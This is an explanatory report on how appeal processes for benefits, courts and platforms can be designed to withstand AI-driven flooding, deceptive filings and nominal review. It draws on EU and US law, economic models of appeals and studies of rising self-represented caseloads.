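# Designing appeal processes that hold up against capable AI

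## What is an appeal channel, and how can AI defeat one?

An appeal is a request to review a decision and change it if it is wrong. People appeal when a welfare agency refuses them a benefit, an insurer declines to pay for a treatment, a platform closes their account or a court rules against them. The *appeal channel* is the whole route for getting such a decision reviewed and changed, from notice to remedy. The *appellant* is the person or organisation that challenges the decision, with or without help from AI. The *decision-maker* is the body responsible for the decision, together with any AI system it uses. The *reviewer* is the official, panel or AI system that looks at the decision again.

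Most of these channels date from a time when a competent appeal took several evenings of work or meant paying a lawyer, and when a convincing false medical report took some skill to produce. AI systems now write both in minutes. Agencies and companies also use AI to make or prepare the decisions that people want to challenge.

### One refused claim, step by step

Imagine a warehouse worker with a damaged spine who applies for a disability benefit. The agency's software scores her application, an official accepts the score, and the agency rejects her claim.

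Her appeal starts with *notice*. She has to learn that there is a decision, that she can challenge it, and the deadline for doing so. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for government based on a workshop of US officials, technologists and advocates, says the notice should disclose any part that an automated process played. A claimant who does not know that software scored her has no reason to suspect a scoring error.

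*Reasons* are the agency's account of why it refused. Landau and colleagues' practical test is whether the claimant, or whoever is helping her, can understand how the agency reached the decision and what she must present to contest it. "Your score was below the threshold" fails both parts of the test, whereas "Our records show that you can stand for six hours" gives her something to disprove.

*Filing* means submitting the appeal and its evidence to the right body on time. The time, money and knowledge this takes, and the stress it causes, are the channel's *friction*, which is hardest on people with the least to spare. Few claimants can afford a lawyer, free legal services are short of staff, and the paperwork takes time away from work or caring for others. *Admission* is the next step, in which someone checks whether the appeal is on time, in the proper form and about something the reviewer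 has power to decide. An appeal that fails this seemingly clerical check ends without anyone having considered whether the claimant was right.

The next step is the *review*, which is internal if the agency re-examines its own decision and external if an independent body does. The reviewer must be able to reconstruct what happened. Landau and colleagues therefore ask that the same inputs still produce the same outputs when a decision is challenged, which requires the agency to keep records of each version of its software. If the agency replaced its scoring model in April and kept no copy, nobody can properly check a refusal from March.

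If the claimant wins, she needs a *remedy*, meaning the benefit and the arrears. A ruling that only sends the claim back to the same software may get her nothing. The last step, which she never sees, is *correction of similar cases*. Software repeats a mistake until somebody changes the code or the data, whereas a human official's mistake may stay in one file. If the software misread one type of hospital form, it will have misread that form for everybody, and most of those people did not appeal. Someone has to find them, reopen their claims and repair the software.

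### What appeals are for

The obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct errors. Landau and colleagues write that automated decisions can go wrong because of bad training data, software that does not match the legal rule, false or missing facts about the individual, or a human who misreads the machine's recommendation. They add that a probabilistic tool will get some cases wrong even when people build and use it perfectly. Better engineering can reduce the number of errors, but some people will still receive wrong decisions.

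A hearing also has value apart from its result, because it lets the claimant present her side to someone who can change the outcome. An agency could check every file quickly and accurately without giving anyone that opportunity. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required that the opportunity be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard".

Appeals can also help the decision-maker find problems in its own system. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track the number and kind of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw serious enough to justify redesigning the system or switching it off. But AI makes appeals easier to draft, so the *appeal rate*, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, can now rise even if the decisions haven't become worse. The *overturn rate* is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes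 the original decision. It is not the error rate of all decisions, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people who lost.

### Contesting a decision, or changing oneself

A refused applicant can contest the decision as wrong, or she can accept it and try to qualify next time. Researchers call the second option *recourse*. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) write that contestation aims to change a past decision, while recourse aims to change a future one. A rejected job applicant who hears that one more internship would have got her an interview has received recourse, but she has learned nothing about whether the firm judged her existing record correctly.

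Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the idea of a wrong decision exact. Applied to the benefit claim, their scheme has three parts:

- The *normatively correct* decision follows the fact that matters. Let y be 1 if the claimant really meets the disability standard and 0 if she does not. The agency should grant the benefit exactly when y = 1.
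- The agency cannot observe y directly, so it relies on features x, such as diagnosis and mobility. Let p(x) be the true probability that y = 1 for someone with those features, and τ the threshold the agency has chosen. The *epistemically correct* decision is to grant when p(x) > τ.
- The agency does not know p either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of her features, x̃, that may contain mistakes. Its *actual* decision is to grant when p̂(x̃) > τ.

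She has normative grounds to contest when the actual decision differs from y, and epistemic grounds when it differs from the decision her true features warrant. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the file wrongly records that she can stand for six hours. The model returns 0.4, so the agency refuses. With the true figure of two hours, the model would have returned 0.7.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence should oblige a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. The first is a false entry of that sort. The second is overruling evidence that the model did not use, such as a surgeon's report for which the form had no field. The third is *predictive multiplicity*, in which several equally well-supported models disagree about this person, so whether she is refused depends on which one the agency happened to pick.

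The explanations AI developers most often offer do not provide this evidence. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, such as that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations, even when they clash with common sense, show only that the model errs on some case similar to the applicant's, not that it erred on hers. Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about errors in data or computation, but they think letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times would partly fix the problem. The limit would matter a good deal if an AI agent ran the tests, because unlimited queries would let it search for whatever answers the model accepts.

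Under both accounts, the person who suffered the error has to find it. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside disputes about the rule itself, such as whether 0.5 is a fair threshold, which a real appellant may well want to raise. But the distinction between recourse and correction is useful for judging real channels. An agency that answers a woman's appeal by advising her to reapply if her spine gets worse has offered her recourse when she asked for a correction.

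### Where the right to a review comes from

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Huang and Grote note that when a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person has at least the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the result. When a statute permits it, as will often happen with public benefits, the statute must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

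Article 22 applies as written for now, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it and other parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before talks could begin, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

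Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles a person to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to take a significant decision about her. The organisation must tell her what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation helps her write an appeal, but the article does not require anyone to hear it.

It is unclear whether a refused claimant could enforce the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but postpones the core rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Those uses include access to essential services, according to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*. The amendments did not alter Article 86. However, under the amended *Article 113*, the postponed rules include nearly all of Article 6, which determines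 whether a system counts as high-risk. The right to an explanation has therefore formally begun to apply before the definition it depends on.

The two laws also treat human involvement differently. Article 22 does not apply when an official actually makes the decision and software only advises. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, as Kowalski summarises them, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

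The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers appeals over social media accounts and posts. It requires all but the smallest platforms to give reasons for a removal or suspension and to run a free internal complaints system. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires government to give notice and a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". Courts decide how much of a hearing is required using a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of an erroneous decision and the likely value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, which includes the cost and administrative burden of providing them. AI can therefore affect how much of a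 hearing the Constitution requires, since a flood of appeals makes every safeguard more expensive. The guarantee does not bind private insurers or platforms; rights against them come from statutes and contracts.

### Four ways to fail

AI can overwhelm an appeal channel with too many appeals, or with appeals too complex to handle. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, call this *flooding* when AI agents cause it and it substantially strains the service. Flooding can be quantitative, with more requests, or qualitative, with more complex ones. Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, have had both. Some of them attribute most of a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. A cap on filings per person would do little to limit the length or complexity of each filing.

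Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 apparent cases of flooding from 11 jurisdictions and coded 60% as quantitative and 90% as qualitative, with half showing both. These shares can't be taken as estimates for flooding in general, because the team included a case only when an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the surge. Officials can recognise AI use far more easily in a long, oddly polished letter than in a rising count of short forms, so the collection may over-represent qualitative cases.

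Deceptive appeals can defeat a channel even when their volume is normal, because the record is false. In Brazil, Schmitz and colleagues found people trying to obtain temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. Those were claims for the benefit, not appeals against its refusal, but a reviewer who has only the papers is no better able to detect false ones than the official who saw them first.

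*A decision-maker can prevent or defeat valid appeals.* Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a short account by two organisers of the 2024 workshop, describes a participant with severe physical disabilities who depends on intensive daily assistance. She told the workshop how hard it had become to challenge the decisions of Idaho's Medicaid agency, which runs public health cover for people on low incomes, once the agency adopted an automated process for assessing need. Opaque letters and claims that a system's workings are trade secrets can have the same effect elsewhere, because people who still have a formal right to appeal cannot find out what to argue against.

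*A reviewer that repeats the first error.* Landau and colleagues imagine software that gives a loan applicant a credit score of 580, and a loan officer who may approve only scores above 580. The officer signs the refusal, but the software has made the decision. If the applicant appeals to a senior officer who uses the same score and rule, a second person signs the refusal without checking whether 580 was right. This is *nominal review*, which has little chance of correcting an error. Replacing the senior officer with another AI system may not help if both systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases (*correlated errors*). Landau and colleagues' remedy is to let the appellant present anything relevant to the legal standard. If that standard is whether care is medically necessary, for example, a patient must be free to prove necessity with facts the software never considered.

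One failure can cause another. An agency with a backlog of appeals has a strong reason to let the software that made the original decisions screen them. This reduces the backlog, but the software tends to repeat its original errors. The backlog also gives the agency a respectable excuse for making appeals harder to file.

### Attack and accumulation

Most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found involved ordinary people using a chatbot in good faith. A German court can fall behind even if none of its claimants has done anything improper. Some cases did involve abuse of the system, either through organised campaigns, such as the mass challenges to the registration of American voters, or by individuals acting in bad faith for money, as with the Brazilian certificates. Firms that file claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds, a business much older than AI, fall between the good-faith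 users and the abusers.

A single filing is often not enough to tell which of these is at work. Vexatious litigants, people who bring one meritless case after another, may be entitled to file each case, and the harm comes from the total. An honest surge may contain many valid appeals that friction used to suppress, as well as many hopeless ones. Schmitz and colleagues saw no evidence that the German claimants' chances of success had risen.

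Intent is just as hard to judge on the decision-maker's side. An agency may send incomprehensible letters because confusion saves money, or because nobody tested them on a claimant, and the claimant is stuck either way. But intent affects how each side responds to a fix. A clearer letter solves the problem if the agency was careless, but an agency that wants fewer appeals can move the obstacle to the next step. Likewise, honest claimants will mostly keep to a new filing limit, while an organised campaign will look for a way round it.

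## What happens to an appeal channel when filing becomes nearly free?

Making appeals harder to file keeps out people with good cases, but it can also save the reviewer's time. A claimant who knows that an agency misread her file has more reason to spend three evenings on an appeal than one who suspects that the agency was right. If filing takes about the right amount of effort, most people who appeal will have been wronged by the agency. AI drafting reduces that effort for everyone, including claimants who suspect that the agency was right.

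### Appeals as a way of finding errors

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out a standard economic model of this idea in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). He asked why a society should pay for appeals when it could spend the money on better first decisions. He answered that the person who lost often knows whether something went wrong. Appeals therefore add costs only in cases that somebody thinks worth reopening, while better trials cost more in every case.

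Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, puts the model into one line of algebra. Let g be what the appellant gains by winning, a her private cost of appealing, and b a fee the state charges (or a subsidy, if b is negative). Let q be the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong decision, and r the chance that it reverses a correct one. A person appeals when her chance of success times the gain exceeds her cost, so only the victims of error appeal when

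rg < a + b < qg.

In Shavell's example, winning an appeal is worth $100,000, and the appeals court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 30% of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $80,000 on average to a litigant the trial court wronged and $30,000 to one it correctly ruled against, so if appealing costs $50,000, only wronged litigants appeal. If it cost only $10,000, everyone would appeal, and the state could deter the litigants who weren't wronged by adding a $40,000 fee. If it cost $100,000, nobody would appeal, and a $50,000 subsidy would lead only the wronged litigants to do so.

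The basic model assumes that people who lose can recognise an error, all face the same cost and all stand to gain the same amount. The reviewer doesn't have to be very accurate, but q must be larger than r, or no fee can separate the two groups. The reviewer must also judge each case without drawing any conclusion from the fact that someone appealed.

Shavell also shows that appeals are worth having if the harm from an uncorrected error exceeds the cost of an appeal plus the expected harm from errors the reviewer misses. Suppose an uncorrected error does $500,000 of harm, an appeal costs $150,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The appeal's cost plus the $100,000 of expected harm from missed errors comes to $250,000, so appeals are worth having. A state with a good appeals court can therefore sensibly spend less on the accuracy of first decisions, but an agency that does so depends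 on its appeals continuing to work.

Real appeals are not sorted as neatly as this. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, put the share of US appeals that fail at about three-quarters. If only the victims of error appealed and the courts caught 80% of errors, only a fifth would fail. Appeals courts' deference to trial judges may explain some of the gap, but the figure suggests that many people with weak cases were appealing long before AI could help them.

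### The same refusals at two prices

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Winning an appeal is worth $500. The chance of winning is 0.8 if the refusal was wrong and 0.05 if it was right, so an appeal is worth $400 on average to a wrongly refused claimant and $25 to a rightly refused one. If filing costs more than $25 but less than $400, only wrongly refused claimants can expect to gain from appealing.

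If filing an appeal costs $100, only the 1,000 wrongly refused people appeal, and the reviewer corrects 800 errors. If it costs $5, all 10,000 appeal. The reviewer then does ten times the work and still corrects only 800 errors, while also reversing 450 correct refusals.

That result depends on every wrongly refused person already being able to appeal for $100. Suppose instead that appealing would cost half of them more than $400, because they are ill, read the language poorly or would need a lawyer. Those 500 people don't appeal, and the channel corrects only 400 errors. When AI cuts everyone's cost to $5, they appeal too, and corrections double to 800.

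| | Everyone can file for $100 | Half of the wrongly refused face more than $400 | Everyone can file for $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to review | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Wrong outcomes that remain | 200 | 600 | 650 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% | 12.5% |

So a court administrator who complains of a flood of hopeless appeals and a legal aid lawyer who sees wronged people finally getting a hearing can both be right, even about the same channel. The last column has 9,500 more appeals than the middle one. Of these, 9,000 come from people the agency refused correctly and 500 from people it wronged.

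Whether the change is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. When filing is nearly free, 400 more people get the benefit they were due, and 450 more get it who were not entitled to it. Someone who thinks it much worse to deny a disabled woman her income than to pay someone who doesn't qualify will accept that trade. But each additional correction takes about 24 more reviews, so if a review costs more than about $21, the agency spends more to find each error than the $500 the claimant receives.

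The appellant has no reason to consider that expense. In his 2010 paper, Shavell points out that appellants do not pay the court's costs or their opponents', which tends to produce too many appeals. In his model, the obvious remedy is a fee. Once AI has reduced everyone's private cost to $5, a $95 fee would bring the total back to $100, which the people who used to face $400 could also afford. The reviewer would get 1,000 appeals and correct 800 errors. But a $95 fee is a much larger obstacle for someone whose only income the agency has just refused, and the model does not account for differences in how much money appellants have. Shavell himself saw substantial impediments to using fees this way, partly because the authorities lack the information to set them.

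### Who was staying out

Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, gives some idea of how many people with good cases friction excludes from US civil law. Lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, and low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92% of their significant civil legal problems. Arbel adds that many people never consider whether a claim is worth the cost, because they don't see what happened to them as a legal wrong. A housekeeper whose employer pays her half the agreed wage may say that he "stiffed" her without thinking of it as a breach of contract. A chatbot can identify the legal wrong as well as write the letter.

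But Arbel also argues that the barriers that block valid claims block abusive ones too, and that nobody can confidently predict the net effect of removing those barriers. Estimates of unmet legal need mostly count people with good cases, so they understate the number of unfiled weak cases.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that AI agents can reduce every kind of friction, including the effort of writing and the strain of repeated, demoralising contact with officials. Individuals rarely calculate whether an appeal is worthwhile as exactly as Shavell's appellants do, but Schmitz and colleagues argue that demand across a whole population still often rises when a service becomes easier to use, as Shavell's model predicts. Years before ChatGPT, an app for requesting city services in Boston increased reports by 33%.

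An early study of US federal courts, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), used features of the text to flag complaints by self-represented litigants that looked AI-drafted. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so repeat litigants do not explain the whole pattern. These were new lawsuits, not appeals, and the study shows only an association. The higher dismissal rate could mean that AI encourages weaker cases, or that it leads people with decent cases to present them badly.

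Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is more hopeful. It interprets other research on the same courts, by Shah and Levy, as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy do not draw that conclusion themselves.

### Beliefs, long shots and what an appeal signals

People decide whether to appeal based on what they believe their chances are, and they may be badly wrong. Hylton and Kim (2026) show in *The Economics of Appeals* that if litigants are pessimistic enough, appeals courts will do little to correct errors. In the benefit example, a woman who was wrongly refused and puts her chance of winning at 10% expects to gain $50, so she won't spend $100 on an appeal she would probably win. A man who was rightly refused but puts his chance at 30% expects to gain $150, so he appeals.

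AI could therefore improve the sorting even as it makes filing easier. A chatbot that told the woman that the agency had recorded the wrong medical figure, and told the man that the agency had applied the rule correctly, would do some of the sorting that the difficulty of filing used to do. A chatbot that told both of them they had a strong case would make matters worse, because people who can barely judge their own chances would be relying on bad advice when filing is already easy.

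Even a well-informed appellant will file an appeal that is likely to fail if it costs little enough. If an appeal costs $5, a rightly refused claimant who knows she has only a 5% chance of winning still expects a profit of $20. Daily Journal's *A flood at the courthouse door* makes the same point about litigants with lawyers. They used to skip motions that were unlikely to succeed because each was expensive to prepare, but that expense is disappearing.

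Better drafting might also break the separation even if the cost of filing stayed the same. If a polished but misleading argument raised the chance of reversing a correct refusal from 5% to 30%, an appeal would be worth $150 to a rightly refused claimant, and a filing cost of $100 would no longer deter her. The fee would have to rise to restore the separation, and the range of fees that could do so would shrink as r approached q.

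Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995) was an early challenge to the assumption that a reviewer draws no conclusion from the existence of an appeal. It argues that a rational judge would draw one. If only victims of error appeal, the judge can reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. But then everyone who lost has a reason to appeal, and filing no longer distinguishes victims of error from those who lost correctly.

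Shavell replied in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) that judges are supposed to decide on what happened at trial. The teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed that a judge who cited the bare fact of an appeal as a reason would be acting improperly. Schwartz had anticipated this defence and thought it inadequate, because a rule against drawing an inference from the appeal itself gives judges no incentive to obey it. Other economists have built the inference into their models. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Appealing judgments* (2000), the appeals court uses the defendant's decision whether to appeal to improve its estimate of how a still higher court would read the law.

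When filing is cheap, the danger is the opposite of the one that worried Schwartz. At a cost of $100, every appellant in the benefit example has a good case. At $5, only one in ten does, the same proportion as among all refusals, so the reviewer learns nothing from the decision to appeal. A reviewer who notices how many appeals are hopeless may start to discount good evidence. Suppose a doctor's letter is four times as likely to appear in the file of a wrongly refused claimant as in that of a rightly refused one. If half of all appellants have good cases, an appellant with the letter has an 80% chance of having one. If only one in ten does, the chance is about 31%, so she is less likely to be believed even though her evidence is the same.

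### Why queues grow so suddenly

So far the reviewer has handled ten times as many files with the same care. Real reviewers have a fixed number of hours, and the effect of extra appeals depends heavily on how busy they already are. For the simplest queue, in which one reviewer takes files in order and both arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average time a file spends in the system is

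mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

The mean time for an appeal includes both the wait and the review. If the reviewer can finish 100 appeals a week and 80 arrive, the mean time is 1/20 of a week, or about 0.35 days. It rises to 1.4 days at 95 arrivals and 7 days at 99, so the last four weekly appeals add far more delay than the previous fifteen.

Delay rises so steeply because the reviewer can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. A busy week leaves a backlog that only spare capacity in later weeks can clear. A reviewer with room for 20 extra files a week soon clears it, but one with room for a single extra file takes much longer. If 110 appeals arrive each week, about ten more than the reviewer can handle, the average delay never settles, and the backlog grows by more than 500 files in a year.

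Real tribunals have several reviewers, fixed notice periods and hearings to arrange, so these figures don't predict how many days an appeal will take. But waits in most queues rise steeply near full capacity, and many public services operate near that point. Schmitz and colleagues attribute the lack of spare capacity to tight budgets, inefficiency and, in some places, legal duties to keep overheads low. They also note that some governments knowingly tolerate administrative burdens that hold down demand. A service staffed for that reduced demand has little room to absorb more appeals when the burdens fall.

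Longer appeals reduce capacity even if their number stays the same. Suppose 80 still arrive each week, but AI-written submissions make each one take 20% longer to review. Capacity drops from 100 a week to about 83, and the mean time rises from 0.35 days to 2.1. If each takes 25% longer, capacity drops to 80 and the queue never stabilizes. The agency may add to the reading by using AI to write its own responses. An essay on AI as Normal Technology argues that when both sides of a dispute have AI, each must produce more and better legal work to reach the same result.

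The president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, a workplace tribunal, blames AI for its record caseload. He said that cases were taking longer to resolve even though the tribunal had tried to increase its capacity. The legal academics Tomlinson and Meers, who relay his account in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, caution that it is not yet clear how much of such growth in caseloads AI has caused.

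A long queue is a poor way to discourage weak appeals. If an appeal costs $5 to file and a rightly refused claimant has a 5% chance of winning $500, the claimant would give up only if waiting reduced the value of winning to below $100. The same delay would reduce the value of winning by more than four-fifths for people with good cases, some of whom have no income while they wait.

### How overload turns into nominal review

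A reviewer can avoid a visible backlog by spending less time on each file. Someone who works 40 hours a week and finishes 100 appeals spends an average of 24 minutes on each. If arrivals rise from 95 to 110 a week, cutting the average to 21 minutes keeps the mean time in the system at 1.4 days. If they rise tenfold, to 950, keeping that mean requires cutting the average to about two and a half minutes per file, and the waiting-time statistics would not show the difference.

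Hurried reviews lower q, the chance that the reviewer notices a wrong refusal. In a few minutes a reviewer can check that the agency's letter is in order and that the score falls below the threshold, but probably can't compare the score with the hospital records. Suppose the chance of correcting a wrong refusal falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of reversing a correct one from 0.05 to 0.02. All 10,000 people still have a reason to appeal at $5, but the reviewer corrects only 200 errors, fewer than when half of the wronged claimants could not afford to file.

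In this example, nearly free filing helps wronged claimants as a group only while the reviewer catches more than 40% of wrong refusals. Below that rate, the channel corrects fewer errors than the 400 it corrected before the change. Claimants then lose at review the access they gained at filing, and the review is nominal even if a reviewer signs every file.

The overturn rate falls from 80% to 12.5% only because more people with weak cases appeal, and then to 3.8% when reviewers hurry. The rate alone doesn't separate these causes, so an agency could present the whole decline as evidence that most appeals are hopeless. Measuring how much of the decline comes from careless review requires knowing how many of the original refusals were wrong.

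Courts have shortened their procedures under pressure before. By the late twentieth century, US federal appeals courts had made oral argument and published opinions the exception, and law clerks and central staff screened cases to decide how much of a judge's time each should get.

A short review is acceptable if it leads to a longer one where needed. In his 2010 paper, Shavell proposes letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary review. In his hypothetical example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%, and only the 90% cases go on to a full appeal. On those figures, the preliminary review is worth holding when the appellant's initial chance is above about 23%, and going directly to a full appeal is better above about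 69%. But the scheme relies on appellants with poor prospects staying away, and most of them will request a preliminary review if it costs them nothing.

Courts and legislatures can also respond by changing the rules, adjustments that Arbel calls *legal thermostats*. Courts under pressure may demand stronger evidence, raise the standard of proof or treat more grievances as too small to consider. Arbel fears that people who finally gain access to the courts will find that their rights have narrowed. A stricter standard of proof reduces the caseload, but it also defeats some valid claims, and unlike a backlog, it may remain after the surge has passed.

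Overload also weakens the agency's incentive to decide well in the first place. That incentive is one of the strongest arguments for cheap appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, models a decision-maker who wants to depart from the correct decision without triggering an appeal. A claimant appeals only if she would gain more than the appeal costs her. If she is due $500 and an appeal costs $100, the agency can pay her $400 and avoid an appeal. If an appeal costs $5, it has to pay at least $495. In the basic version of the model, nobody appeals because the threat is enough, and Shavell concludes that the state should subsidise appeals completely. He notes that the conclusion changes when decision-makers are unsure who will appeal, since some appeals then take place and cost money. When only the claimant can appeal, as with benefits, the threat also doesn't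 prevent overpayment.

The prospect of an appeal may instead make some first decision-makers less careful. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, distinguish judges who fear the embarrassment of a reversal from judges who mainly want the final outcome to be right. The possibility of an appeal makes the first kind more careful, but it can make the second kind less careful, because they expect the appeals court to catch their mistakes. If benefit officials think like the second kind and reviewers are hurried, claimants may not get a careful decision at either stage.

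The threat in Shavell's model works because the reviewer is certain to correct a wrong decision. If the reviewer instead corrects only one wrong decision in five, an agency that underpays every claimant by $100 keeps an average of $80 per claimant, before the cost of the reviews, even if they all appeal.

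## Is AI already flooding courts, tribunals and complaints bodies?

Caseloads are rising fast in many courts and tribunals, and several of the judges who run them blame AI. In US federal courts, people without a lawyer brought nearly 80% more civil cases in fiscal 2025 than in an average year before ChatGPT. AI-written text became more common in those courts' files over roughly the same period. It is harder to show that AI caused the increase, and some of the tribunals with the worst backlogs began to fall behind before ChatGPT existed.

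### A search across twelve countries

Schmitz and colleagues made the widest search for flooding so far. They asked a language model with web access to list services that AI use might be straining in 12 countries, covering the same 13 areas of government in each, from benefits and tax to freedom of information. They then used further model calls to research nearly all of the 2,288 candidates and challenge the findings, and a person made the final decision on each. That left the 84 cases mentioned earlier, about 4% of the candidates.

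A case had to meet three criteria:

- AI could plausibly make the service cheaper to use in some specific way, such as by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Good evidence, usually an official statement or action, showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted this mechanism. A rising count was not enough by itself.
- A government source or a reputable outside one, such as an established newspaper or a legal journal, had blamed AI for the change.

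The last criterion eliminated the most candidates. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Courts and legal services supplied the most cases (19), followed by regulatory complaints (10) and benefits (9). In 87% of the cases, a chatbot wrote the text and a person did everything else by hand. The team did not yet see agents working through government websites on their own.

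These 84 cases can't show how common flooding is, because the search kept only positive findings. It left out services where demand stayed level, and those where demand rose just as much but no official mentioned AI. Many genuine cases may also be missing because nobody made a public statement about them. The cases also can't establish what caused the flooding, because only 25 of them come with figures for demand over time, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT was released.

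Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But officials could share a mistake because they read the same news about AI, and a court president with a growing backlog will find AI a convenient explanation. Individual cases can also be attributed to AI on very little evidence. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge raises concerns over litigants in person, AI-generated arguments* reports that Mr Justice Kimblin, in England, began to suspect AI when the odd word "academicity" appeared, formatted in the same way, in the papers of two separate self-represented litigants in one week. He added that his concern might be ill-founded.

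### Federal courts in the United States

US federal courts publish detailed records of every civil case, so researchers can check whether the pattern of growth looks like the work of AI. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) used records of more than 4.5 million cases, leaving out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, which ended that September, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490 in 2025.

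The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall. This suggests that many of the newcomers would not otherwise have sued, although some litigants may have dropped their lawyers while others hired one.

Cohen-Sasson, using a slightly different set of 2.8 million cases, found almost the same rise. He also found that the self-represented share of filings had been growing by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then grew by about three points a year, with no sudden jump at the release. Gradual adoption of AI would produce this pattern, but so would any other pressure that built up over those years.

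Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, added a comparison group. They set ordinary litigants in 89 federal districts beside prisoners in the same districts, who use the same courts but mostly can't use a chatbot. If A is the self-represented share among ordinary cases and P the share among prisoners' cases, their estimate for 2025 is

(A in 2025 − A in 2022) − (P in 2025 − P in 2022).

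This was 0.3 points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025, or 5.7 in 2025 after adjusting for earlier trends. The 6.6 is larger than the raw rise of 5.2 points partly because the prisoners' share fell.

The comparison controls for anything that affected everyone in a district's courts, such as a new way of recording cases or a pandemic backlog, but not for pressures that prisoners don't face, such as credit card debt. Prisoners are also an imperfect comparison group because about 90% of them already represent themselves, so that share has little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues still found a large relative increase when they used odds instead of percentages, which partly corrects for this, but they do not conclude what caused it.

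### Where the growth happened

If AI caused the rise, self-representation should have grown most where writing the complaint was the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues give the share of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer:

| Type of case | 2010–2022 average | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | +12.4 |
| Other claims under federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% | +10.3 |
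| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% | +4.5 |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | +2.5 |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | +0.5 |
| Social Security | 6.4% | 4.0% | −2.4 |
| Immigration | 27.5% | 24.7% | −2.8 |

The pattern mostly fits. A civil rights complaint is largely a factual story that a chatbot can help to tell, whereas a patent case needs experts and months of technical argument. In California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear, Zhang and colleagues found no rise. This is a reason not to assume, as Shah and Levy do, that the effect is probably larger in state courts than in federal ones.

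The Social Security figure matters most for appeals. In these cases, a claimant asks a federal judge to review an agency's refusal of benefits, so they are the closest cases in the table to the refused disability claim in the first section. Shah and Levy list benefit appeals among the categories with the largest increases, but two other studies, one by Cohen-Sasson and one by Zhang and colleagues, found that self-representation in Social Security cases fell. Zhang and colleagues point out that representatives with legally capped fees handle most of these claims. A claimant who can already get a representative on those terms gains less from a free drafting tool.

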